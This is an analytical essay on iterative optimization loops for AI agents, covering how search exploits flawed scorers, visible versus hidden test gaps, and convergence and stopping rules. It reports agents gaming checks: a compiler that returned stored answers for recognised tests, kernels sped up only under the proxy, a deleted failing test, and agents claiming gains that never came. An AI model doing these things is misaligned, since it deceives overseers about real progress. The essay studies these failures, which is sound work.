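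These precautions weaken if several searches share the same items. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if a competitor has M accounts, the Ladder needs roughly M/ε³ items for an error of ε. A company that runs ten loops against one selection set, each with its own Ladder, would need about ten times as many items for the same guarantee.

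## Does longer search lead agents to exploit the scorer?

Fresh test items can expose a lucky score, but they help little when the scorer rewards the wrong thing. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a loop that rewrote the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop kept whichever instructions brought the model's ratings closest to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the scoring program filled in a 3 for each missing rating. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the model's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop accepted the rewrite.

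These instructions would probably have scored about as well on new code, because the fault was in the scoring program, not in the choice of items. A candidate exploits the scorer when it earns its score in a way that does not serve the true objective.

Some faults in a scorer don't invite exploitation. Wahi points out that a scorer which gives every output the same undeserved bonus still ranks them correctly. But when a fault favours some candidates, longer search could plausibly make exploitation more common, especially since later rounds build on any exploit the loop has accepted. Each round also gives the agent another chance to improve the output legitimately, so only experiments can show which effect is larger.

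### Visible tests and hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and these check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a single hidden test runs a query that needs all three. The specification says that the program must handle such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The result of interest is

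```
gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed
```

Zhao and colleagues carried out about 2,000 runs with the agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. A team therefore could not have used the visible score alone to tell good programs from bad ones.

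The gap was larger on larger tasks. Zhao and colleagues say in the abstract that it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the body of the paper they give 27 points and apply the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The 27-point figure is the one to use, and it describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. The average gap also grew, but they give no rate. Code size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one.

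Code size is not the same thing as length of search, and part of the trend may have a simple cause. The larger tasks have hardly any more visible tests than the smaller ones:

| Task size | Average lines in the reference program | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

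An agent building a large system therefore gets far less guidance per line of code. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the number of possible interactions between features also grows faster than the number of features.

Stronger models had smaller gaps because they passed more of the hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues measured strength by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is a crude proxy for programming ability. No model's gap fell to zero, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, still had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Much stronger models have appeared since. The trend suggests that their gaps would be smaller, but the size of the improvement can't be estimated from it.

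### More steps, and other ways to search

In these runs an outer loop repeatedly asked the coding agent for a new version of the whole program. Zhao and colleagues compared three such loops:

- Linear refines a single program step by step and returns the last version.
- Autoresearch also refines a single program, but keeps the version with the best visible score.
- AIDE grows a tree of programs. It can start a new draft, repair a broken program or improve a working one, and it favours the highest scorer.

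Overall, the search method mattered less than the model, and none of the three search methods was reliably safer. With Codex, AIDE had the best hidden score and Autoresearch had the largest gap. With OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap and the other two did better. With Claude Code, the choice of method made little difference.

Longer search did not close the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps. In the worst tenth of runs, it stayed high throughout and often grew. The typical gap was flatter under Autoresearch than under AIDE or Linear, but it did not disappear.

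The gap between visible and hidden scores can grow even while the program improves. The gap cannot exceed the visible score, so a program that passes 20% of the visible tests has a gap of at most 20 points. If an agent then raises its visible score from 50% to 100% and its hidden score from 40% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 to 40 points, although the program is better. The curves are therefore good evidence that extra steps do not fix the problem, but much weaker evidence that they lower real performance.

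Real performance clearly fell in one run. On the task of writing a C compiler, Codex under AIDE produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the run, it produced a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. AIDE selected this program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Stopping before then would have left the team with the genuine compiler.

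Keeping the highest-scoring candidate is dangerous whenever an exploit can outscore a genuine solution. In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), a language model wrote programs for a cloud-scheduling task. The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, while programs that used the evaluation code to choose their answers typically scored above 0.015. The researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This can fix the results afterwards, but they could choose that limit only because they had read the programs and knew how high the genuine ones scored.

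### Gaming or unfinished work?

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign that the agent gamed the tests. They argue that the hidden tests add no requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. But a program that fails a combination test may just be unfinished. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap is a difference in test outcomes, whereas other benchmarks check directly for stored answers or altered tests.

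The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits like the stored answers were rare. More often, the agent had built each feature separately and the features could not share information. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had created. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate. Human programmers also write code like this when they work through a list of tests one at a time.

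They also tried adding combination tests to the visible set. This should close the gap if agents could build a coherent program but had no reason to. On one database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each counts for nine points. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it barely changed. Some agents probably lacked a signal to build a coherent program, while others weren't able to build one.

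The results for a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision are another reason for caution. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for the unsupervised AIDE runs. But 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from a standard suite for C compilers, and its developer had already tested it on more than 900 programs from that suite, all of which it passed. If it passed all 150, it passed only about 66% of the other hidden tests, and the gap on tests that were new to it is about 31 points.

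Nearly all the compiler's failures were on invalid programs that it should have rejected. The standard suite never checks for this, so nothing in the compiler's development had pushed it to reject them. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking by a human-guided process. It seems more natural to call it a gap in the tests, and it shows that visible and hidden scores can differ greatly without any human or model looking for a shortcut.

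The distinction matters mainly for deciding what to do next, since the visible score is about equally misleading in both cases. More rounds and better tests may complete an unfinished program, but they will not turn a table of stored answers into a compiler.

Some experiments can more clearly distinguish exploiting the scorer from doing poor work. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants a shortcut in the data that the agent can see but not in the held-out data. An agent that simply did poor work should score poorly on both, so a large difference between the two scores suggests that the agent used the shortcut.

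When a loop edits only prompts, people can also read the resulting prompts. Biddulph and Carroll gave a prompt optimiser flawed scores, and the prompts that produced frequent exploitation usually described the strategy in plain words. Deleting those passages lowered the flawed score and raised true performance. However, the model that made the deletions had been told which exploit to look for, and a few prompts encouraged exploitation indirectly. Biddulph and Carroll also noticed that the optimising models seemed to avoid suggesting exploits until instructed to, which is mildly reassuring about ordinary use.

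### Faster parts that do not speed up the whole

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of the SpecBench work, reports much more alarming numbers. On KernelBench, agents rewrote kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations of a neural network on a graphics chip. The proxy was how fast the kernel ran by itself, and the real measure was how fast a whole model trained with the kernel in place. In 73.8% of these optimisations, the proxy improved but the real measure did not. The same happened in 46.8% of optimisations on ALE-Bench, a set of difficult scheduling, packing and routing problems.

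Zhao and colleagues found that the proxy improved on a larger share of KernelBench tasks than the real measure did, and that the gap grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. They suggest that most of the legitimate gains come in the early steps and that later gains increasingly exist only in the proxy.

The count is a poor estimate of exploitation for two reasons. Any real speedup of zero or less counts against the agent, even if the kernel doesn't exploit the scorer. If a kernel takes up 5% of training time, making it twice as fast speeds up training by only about 2.6%, which measurement noise can easily hide. The count can also rise because more tasks show some proxy gain after 100 steps than after 10. The ALE-Bench figure instead measures overfitting to reused test items, since its proxy is the score on a small set of public problem instances. Testing a program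 on fresh instances would show whether it was tuned too closely to the public ones.

Zhao and colleagues also had the agents review their own search history for signs of exploitation. The results were erratic:

| When the agent reviewed its search | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
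| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

It is hard to see why reviews after 15% of steps should help when reviews after 10% or 20% do not. Reviewing each new best score gave the best result on one benchmark and the worst on the other, though it sounds like the most sensible policy.

### A model that judged its own essays

When the scorer is a model, it can also be misled by what it has read. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had the same model play both author and judge, starting from 23 real college application essays. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Three human readers later graded each version by the same criteria, without seeing the others.

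With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores. By the last round, the human scores were falling while the judge's had levelled off at a high value, except on grammar and punctuation, where both kept improving. With GPT-4, the judge still scored too high, but the human scores recovered in the later rounds. Both models are obsolete, so the experiment is now useful mainly as evidence about the mechanism.

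Pan and colleagues suspected that the author and judge shared blind spots because they were the same model, but one of their own results counts against this as a full explanation. A second copy of the judge, which was given each essay without the conversation that led to it, gave scores close to the human ones. The inflation also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. So the essay alone was not enough to inflate the score, and the shared history seems to have caused much of the inflation. An easy precaution for the retailer is to show the judge only the customer's email and the final reply.

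That precaution will not fix faults that a fresh judge still has, and switching to another company's model may not fix them either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that when models optimise their answers against a judge that has no reference answer, the errors carry over to judges from other model families. It also reports that these errors are preventable.

### A classifier that stopped finding patients

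Running a loop for longer can also make a system worse even when nothing has exploited the scorer. In *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) used a loop called Pythia to write prompts that detect symptoms in doctors' notes. The loop had targets for sensitivity (the share of cases with the symptom that the classifier detects) and specificity (the share of cases without the symptom that it correctly classifies as negative). In each of seven rounds, it rewrote the prompt to improve whichever measure was below its target.

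The loop overcorrected when an edit meant to reduce false alarms made the classifier miss real cases, and the next edit pushed it too far the other way. For brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID that appeared in only 3% of notes, sensitivity on held-out notes swung between 100% and zero. In rounds 3 and 6 the classifier found no cases, yet its accuracy was 95 to 97%, because a classifier that always answers "no" would be right 97% of the time. The retailer has the same problem if one email in 50 reports a dangerous product, because a workflow that ignores every such email loses only two percentage points of accuracy.

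The study's main measure was F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged notes that are true cases, and is low if either is low. On 200 held-out notes the results were:

| Symptom | Share of notes | F1, round 1 | F1, round 7 | Best F1 in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 3% | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 12% | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.76 (round 6) |

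Cagan and colleagues conclude that rarer symptoms lead to more instability. Brain fog fits this pattern, but F1 fell further for shortness of breath than for chest pain, which is about half as common. Brain fog appears in only 3% of the 200 notes, or about six patients, so one missed case changes its sensitivity by about 17 points.

They tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that monitored the results and redirected the loop when a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this produced the highest F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but an F1 of zero on the held-out notes. The second was a selector that, after all seven rounds, picked the version with the best F1 on the development notes. This prevented the collapse, but the selector chose round 1 for all three symptoms, so the six later rounds added nothing to the version it kept.

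Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, recommends letting such a process run and then picking the best outcome. The results support picking the best outcome more than they support letting the process run. AFlow and Autoresearch already keep the best version so far, which protects against a bad final round if the scorer can recognise one. In the compiler run, the same method selected the program with the stored answers.

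### Research agents that exploited less

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), written by much of the SpecBench team, provides the strongest counterexample to a steady drift towards exploitation. It describes a loop in which an outer agent proposed 99 rewrites of an AI research agent's code over eight days. The loop tested each working version on a set of research tasks and kept seven.

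They then tested several versions on KernelBench, which had not been used in the selection. A kernel counted as exploiting the benchmark if it showed a speedup of more than 1.02 times when run by itself, and then either lost more than half of that speedup in real training or crashed.

| Agent | Share of 38 cases with exploitation |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% |
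| Version accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent that human engineers had developed over two years | 39% |

These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 cases. If the cases were independent, the drop from 21 to 12 would be about two standard errors. But each case pairs a kernel with a type of model to train, so some may share a kernel, which would weaken the evidence further. The three-case difference between the final agent and the human-built one could easily be due to chance. The exploit rate also falls if an agent finds fewer speedups of any kind, since a kernel without a speedup cannot count as an exploit. The earlier KernelBench study used a different rule for counting exploits, so its 73.8% is not comparable with the 55% here.

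Still, exploitation fell in a loop that never measured it, plausibly because of how the loop selected its agents. Each research agent worked from visible scores, but the outer loop accepted a rewrite of the agent only if its solutions did better on hidden data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a better visible score than the agent they would have replaced. A loop that selected on the visible score might have accepted them.

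In every prompt for new code, the final agent also includes a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that the solution should be robust. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which changes reduced exploitation. They could rule out one, a new rule for avoiding lucky high scores, because it never changed the agent's choice when they replayed it over the finished runs.

Every agent had the same 20 steps per kernel, so the result does not show what happens when an agent searches for longer. The long search was the outer one, which selected on hidden results, whereas the searches in SpecBench selected on visible tests. For the retailer, the equivalent would be to let the editing model learn from the judge's verdicts but accept a new version only if staff grades improve, which means paying for staff time in every round.

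## What does it mean to say that a loop has converged?

Staff grades cost money in every round, so the retailer will want to know when the loop has finished. The usual word for this is "converged", but people use it for three different claims:

- The output has stopped changing, so each new version is the same as the last or nearly so.
- The score has stopped rising.
- The result is near the best achievable, so no version within reach would do the job much better.

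In a loop like AFlow's, a stable output and a flat score usually occur together, because the loop replaces its current best version only when a new one scores higher. In loops that always carry the newest version forward, such as when a model repeatedly rewrites its own draft, one can occur without the other. Most experiments on convergence use self-revision loops of this kind.

### Stable outputs and flat scores

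Repeated revision can settle on a poor result. Suppose a rule replaces a number x with x/2 + 1, an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Starting from 6, the rule gives 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on. It approaches 2 from any starting point. If quality is highest at x = 5, the loop still settles near 2, even when it starts at 5.

A flat score can be equally misleading. The retailer's sorting step writes a topic label that the drafting step reads. Suppose the workflow passes 36 emails with the current label format and would pass 44 with a better one, but would pass 10 if only one step switched. Every edit to a single step then lowers the score, so a loop that edits one step at a time stays at 36 however long it runs.

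Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, studied teams of agents that each edit one part of a shared solution. Their convergence proof excludes such traps by assuming that

```
gap to the best solution  ≤  (1/μ) · Σ (largest gain from changing one part alone)
```

for some constant μ between 0 and 1. With finitely many solutions, a positive μ exists only if every solution that no single-part change can improve is already optimal. In their robot-routing experiments, μ = 0.43 satisfied the condition at every recorded starting point, so possible single-part gains of one unit in total meant a gap of at most 2.3 units. The retailer can't easily use this bound, because working out μ would normally require knowing the best workflow.

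The score can also be flat while the outputs keep changing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, modelled what happens when a model repeatedly reconsiders its answers. Let c be the probability that it keeps a correct answer and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. Then

```
next accuracy   =  c · accuracy + r · (1 − accuracy)
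final accuracy  =  r / (1 − c + r)
```

Suppose each round of self-correction keeps 95% of correct answers (c = 0.95) and fixes 20% of wrong ones (r = 0.20). Accuracy then approaches 80% from any starting point, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse. At 80%, each round breaks 4% of all answers and repairs another 4%, so the score stays flat while the answers keep changing. A perfect checker that protected correct answers would let accuracy rise to 100%. Yang and colleagues found that the formula behind this limit closely matched five rounds of self-correction across eight models, all of which are now old.

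Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) found a similar loss in *Looping Is Not Reliability* when they forced a small model to keep revising its repairs to 30 short programs. When the model could see up-to-date test results, 82.0% of the programs were correct after one revision but only 67.3% after two, although 84.7% had been correct at some point.

Agreement between several models is not a much better sign of quality. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer questions and then revise their answers after reading each other's. A majority vote on the initial answers scored 76.9% on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 70.5% after five. Much of the difference came from one arithmetic benchmark. In their mathematical model, each agent updates on answers drawn from beliefs that on average match its own, so debate doesn't change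 its expected belief in the correct answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) points out that this result holds only under a symmetry condition, and that debate can help under others.

### When must repeated revision settle?

There is a mathematical condition that guarantees a stable output. A revision rule f is a contraction if, for some q below 1 and every pair of texts x and y,

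```
distance( f(x), f(y) )  ≤  q · distance( x, y )
```

Banach's fixed-point theorem applies to a contraction, which is a rule that reduces the distance between any two points to at most q times what it was, for some fixed q below 1. If the rule maps a closed set (of numbers, say, or of points in ordinary space) into itself, exactly one member of the set is a fixed point, which the rule leaves unchanged. Applying the rule repeatedly leads towards that point from any start in the set, and after k rounds the remaining distance is at most q^k times the initial distance. For example, the rule x/2 + 1 is a contraction with q = 1/2.

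Even then, a small change in the last round need not mean that the loop is close to its fixed point. A standard bound, given for example in *Self-conditioned Flow Map Language Models via Fixed-point Flows* (2026), implies that

```
remaining distance  ≤  q/(1 − q) · last change
```

If the last change was 0.01, the remaining distance is at most 0.01 when the contraction factor q is 0.5, but it can be as large as 0.99 when q is 0.99. Without a contraction, the size of the last change puts no limit on the remaining distance. For example, steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

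Nobody has shown that a language model revising text is a contraction. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, notes that the conditions of the classical theorems can't be verified for changes made by prompting. The model is a black box, and random sampling means that the same text can lead to different revisions, so there is no single rule f to analyse.

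A proof of contraction needs an upper bound on q below 1, and attempts to bound q for the underlying networks have not come close. Newhouse, Hess and Cesista (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained small language models with a guaranteed limit on how much the network can magnify a difference between inputs. A model with a limit below 10 reached 21% accuracy at predicting internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to raise the limit to 10²⁶⁴. The true magnification may be far smaller than the limit, so this does not rule out a contraction.

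Engineers can build the condition into a network's internal calculations, as *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) does, but that doesn't guarantee it holds when a model rewrites text. *RAudit* (2026), a protocol for checking models' reasoning, assumes a similar condition. It derives its fast stopping time from the assumption that disagreement is expected to shrink by a constant factor in each round.

There is also reason to doubt that the condition holds. If a rule turns text A into B and B back into A, the distance between them never shrinks, so the rule can't be a contraction. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found approximate cycles of this kind when eight models paraphrased sentences 15 times. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier, even when the researchers switched between models or prompts. Polishing and translation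 produced similar cycles.

A good editor should also preserve meaning, so two replies that promise different things should not become the same reply. If each settles into its own final version, revision has two fixed points, but a contraction can have only one. At best, revision could be a contraction among texts with the same content.

Whether a loop settles also depends on its instructions. Tacheny found that a model's outputs stayed within a narrow range of meanings when it was asked to paraphrase, but kept shifting in meaning when it was asked to negate its previous output. The paraphrasing result is compatible with the cycles in Wang and colleagues' experiments, since a text can alternate between two wordings while its meaning stays the same.

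### Revisions that shrink to a small remainder

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, measured how quickly revisions shrink. They had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts of machine learning papers ten times each, and measured the edit distance between successive versions as a share of the text's length. At the model's default level of randomness, the average change closely followed

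```
change in round t  ≈  0.0585 · exp(−0.923·t) + 0.0070        (t = 0 for the first revision)
```

In the fitted curve, the share of the text that changes falls from 6.6% in the first revision to 3.0%, 1.6% and 1.1% in the next three, then levels off at about 0.7%. The part above 0.7% decays exponentially, shrinking to about 40% of its size each round. The remaining 0.7% reflects small changes to punctuation and phrasing that continue round after round.

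The experiment does not test whether the loop is a contraction, although the results look like one. A contraction brings different starting texts closer together, whereas Wu and colleagues compared successive versions of the same text. Their results also show that a text left unchanged by one round may not be a fixed point. Under a fixed rule, such a text would never change again. With randomness set to zero, all 50 abstracts went through at least one round unchanged, yet four of them changed again in the last round.

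The prompt probably contributed to the fast decay, because its instructions were to leave good sentences alone and avoid needless paraphrasing. To see whether the abstracts had also improved, Wu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to compare versions of ten of them. It preferred the tenth revision to both the original and the first revision for all ten. This is some evidence that the abstracts improved, but no human expert checked it, and we can't tell from the comparison in which round the improvement stopped.

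Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the changes stay small for several rounds. *LLMSeg* (Hamdi, 2026) used a rule of this kind in a loop that traces objects in images, and measured quality separately because the loop is not guaranteed to converge. 79% of the images met the stability condition before the 12-pass limit, and the median image took six passes. The first four passes gave 2.7 points of the eventual 3.2-point gain in accuracy. Stability was a reasonable signal here, but Hamdi could establish that only by comparing the results with known correct outlines.

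### Stopping when the meaning stops changing

Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested a stopping rule based on meaning. One model call drafts an answer, another criticises it, and the first revises. The rule converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes

```
d_t = 1 − cos( embedding of draft t, embedding of draft t − 1 )
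```

The loop stops once d_t has stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. This is a patience rule applied to meaning instead of a score. A fuller version also stops when the critic approves the draft or a judge model's score fails to rise.

Shrivastava's proof that the loop always ends relies only on a cap of six rounds, which applies whatever the other signals show, so the proof would hold even if the drafts were random strings. An earlier version of the project included the claim that the loop was a contraction, which Shrivastava withdrew for lack of support. In the experiment, distances fell on average, but they fell steadily in only about 5% of runs.

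The test used 60 questions from HotpotQA and an 8-billion-parameter model as writer, critic and judge. The judge's score runs from 0 to 1, and six rounds averaged 0.670. Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once and applied every stopping rule to the same drafts.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Score compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
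| Embedding distance | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Single draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full rule, with a judge in every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best-scored round, chosen afterwards | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

The embedding rule saved 38% of the tokens at about the same measured quality. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 0.017 for the difference in score, so a real loss of 0.03 remains possible. Always stopping after three rounds saved more tokens with no measurable loss in quality, so the test gives no evidence that tracking changes in meaning works better than a lower cap on rounds. The full rule stopped sooner than either, but its judge used so many tokens that the total was more than twice that of running all six rounds.

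A single draft scored 0.030 higher than six rounds, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.17), so the result does not show that revision made the answers worse. Shrivastava acknowledges that revision might help more with longer writing than with HotpotQA's short answers.

The embedding distance between two drafts can be small even when the text has changed substantially. In one of the runs, an answer grew from 110 words to 162 between the third and fourth drafts, but the distance was only 0.007. Adding "not" to one of the retailer's sentences about refunds could likewise change the embedding very little but matter a lot to the customer.

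The last row of the table is an oracle that picks the highest-scoring of the six drafts for each question. Shrivastava takes the oracle's gain of 0.115 as evidence that a much better draft exists for each question and that the open problem is to find it. But the scores are noisy, so picking the highest inflates the result through the optimiser's curse. The very small p-value (about 4 × 10⁻¹¹) is not evidence against this, because the oracle by definition never scores below the sixth draft on any question.

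A rough calculation suggests that some or all of the oracle's gain could be noise. The comparison between the single draft and six rounds implies that the difference between two drafts' scores has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across questions. If all of that variation were independent judging error, each score would have an error of about 0.12. The highest of six such scores would average 1.27 standard deviations, or 0.15, above the mean, which is more than the oracle gained. But some of the variation must come from real differences between drafts, and errors on similar drafts are probably correlated, so the share of noise is unknown. Judging the chosen drafts again would give a fairer estimate of the gain.

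### Progress that exists only in the loop's records

A loop can keep recording progress after the real work has stalled, or appear to finish only because the check it was failing has been removed. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026), a case study of agents that repair software tests, describes a scenario that kept failing until the seventh retry, when deleting the test case produced "apparent convergence".

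Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups, which a simulator calculated from the site's features, such as page size and the number of steps to register. The agent had no access to the simulator. The first loop accepted any change the agent claimed was an improvement. In the second, a stronger model judged the change after reading the files, the edits and its own earlier verdicts. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose.

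Each arrangement had three runs of six rounds. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but sign-ups did not rise in 56% of them. The table shows averages. The starting level was 33.3 sign-ups.

| Who decides | Accepted changes that brought no gain | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
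| Simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run where the agent judged its own changes, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds, then fell to 91 over the next three as the agent added customer quotes and other plausible extras. The loop recorded all six rounds as improvements. The stronger judge caught some of the harmful changes but also rejected 38% of the real improvements, because the files contained no information about how users would respond.

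Park and Choi then gave the agent a different task, with five requirements that anyone could check by reading the files. The judge made no false acceptances on this task, but half of the changes that the agent accepted based on its own claims still brought no gain. So a model judge can be enough when it can read the evidence of success directly, but the agent's own claims were uninformative on both tasks.

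In a further test, the simulator reported to the agent only whether it had accepted a change, without any numbers. Final sign-ups averaged 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. This suggests that most of the benefit came from rejecting bad changes, though three runs are too few to rule out a smaller benefit from the numbers.

Park and Choi had seen the same pattern in a commercial web service, where an agent loop ran for 61 cycles over six weeks. It accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while sign-ups, payments and visits stayed flat or at zero. That case had no control group. The experiment used one agent and a simulator whose designers decided which changes help, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real websites.

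The simulator also had no sampling noise, whereas real sign-ups vary from week to week, and it was only a proxy. In one round the agent removed the step where users confirm their email address, and simulated sign-ups rose. The judge rejected the change because it would mostly add unverified accounts, and a real business might well have agreed with the judge.

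## When do loops stop too soon?

A patience rule stops a loop after several rounds without a new best, whether the loop has run out of improvements or has just been unlucky. If each round independently has a 20% chance of producing a new best, the probability that five rounds in a row fail is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

Those figures apply to one stretch of five rounds, and a run contains many. The table shows how a five-round rule affects a loop limited to 20 rounds, the settings AFlow uses.

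| Chance of improvement per round | Chance that the next five rounds all fail | Average rounds before the loop stops | Improvements found on average | Improvements in a full 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.33 | 9.7 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 1 |

At 20%, the rule stops about nine in ten runs before round 20. Only 23% of runs would reach round 14, where Zhang and colleagues found AFlow's best workflow for the MBPP programming problems.

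AFlow is slower to stop than a rule that waits for a new best, because any workflow that enters its top three restarts the count. Suppose that scores were independent draws from one fixed distribution. Once the loop has scored ten workflows, there is a 67% chance that the next five bring no new best, but only a 26% chance that none of them enters the top three. Under the same assumption, the chance of a new best falls from one in five at the fifth workflow to one in twenty at the twentieth. The gaps between new bests therefore get longer as a run goes on, even if the editing model works as well as ever, and a fixed five-round limit becomes more likely to end the run.

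### What a dry spell leaves open

Nobody running a real loop knows the chance that a round will bring an improvement. Suppose half of all loops still have a 20% chance of improving in each round, while the other half can't improve any further. Loops in the first group have a 33% chance of going five rounds without improvement, and loops in the second group are certain to. About a quarter of the loops that have just gone five rounds without improvement could therefore still improve.

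Failures can also come in clusters, contrary to the independence assumption. If the editing model keeps returning to the same bad idea, five failures may be little more evidence than one, and a different idea might work at once. The incumbent may also have had a lucky score, which would make the loop reject candidates that are really better, as in the lock-in that Hu and Tang suspected.

The calculation also doesn't account for the size of improvements. For the retailer, five more rounds, each with a 10% chance of an improvement, may be worth running if an improvement means ten more emails out of 50, but may not be if it means only one.

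### Agents that stop after handing in work

In many systems, the agent doing the work decides when to stop, rather than following a fixed rule. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 665 runs from AutoLab and 1,517 from FrontierSWE, two benchmarks in which an agent works for hours on a research or software engineering task. Time limits were 2 to 12 hours on AutoLab and 20 hours on FrontierSWE. The runs have scores for intermediate versions of the work as well as the final one, but only 724 of the FrontierSWE runs have a complete record.

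On AutoLab, 66% of runs ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the time limit. On FrontierSWE, 77% of runs ended early, at a median of 53% of the limit. FrontierSWE doesn't record why a run ended, but 98.5% of the runs that ended early did so soon after the agent had submitted a version for grading.

Agents tended to stop after submitting work, whether or not it was an improvement. On AutoLab, the last submission before a stop was a new best 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the same runs' other submissions. On FrontierSWE, the figures were 30% and 44%. The current score did not predict stopping on either benchmark.

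In 87% of the final messages in the AutoLab logs, the agent claimed that the work was complete, and in 26% it claimed to have reached an optimum, a theoretical limit or diminishing returns. Claims of the second kind were somewhat informative, since 24% of the runs that ended with one were overtaken by another run of the same model on the same task, compared with 46% of the runs that ended with some other claim of completion. About 11% of the stops were unintended. The agent had announced a next step and then ended its turn, written a command as ordinary text, or waited for approval from a user who wasn't there.

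Early stops can also make progress appear to level off when scores are averaged over many runs, because a finished run adds no further gains. In AutoLab, the average rate of improvement fell from 79.7 points per full time limit in the early part of the runs' allotted time to 9.1 in the late part. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of that fall, measured on a logarithmic scale, to runs ending and the rest to slower progress in the runs that continued.

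### Dry spells and headroom

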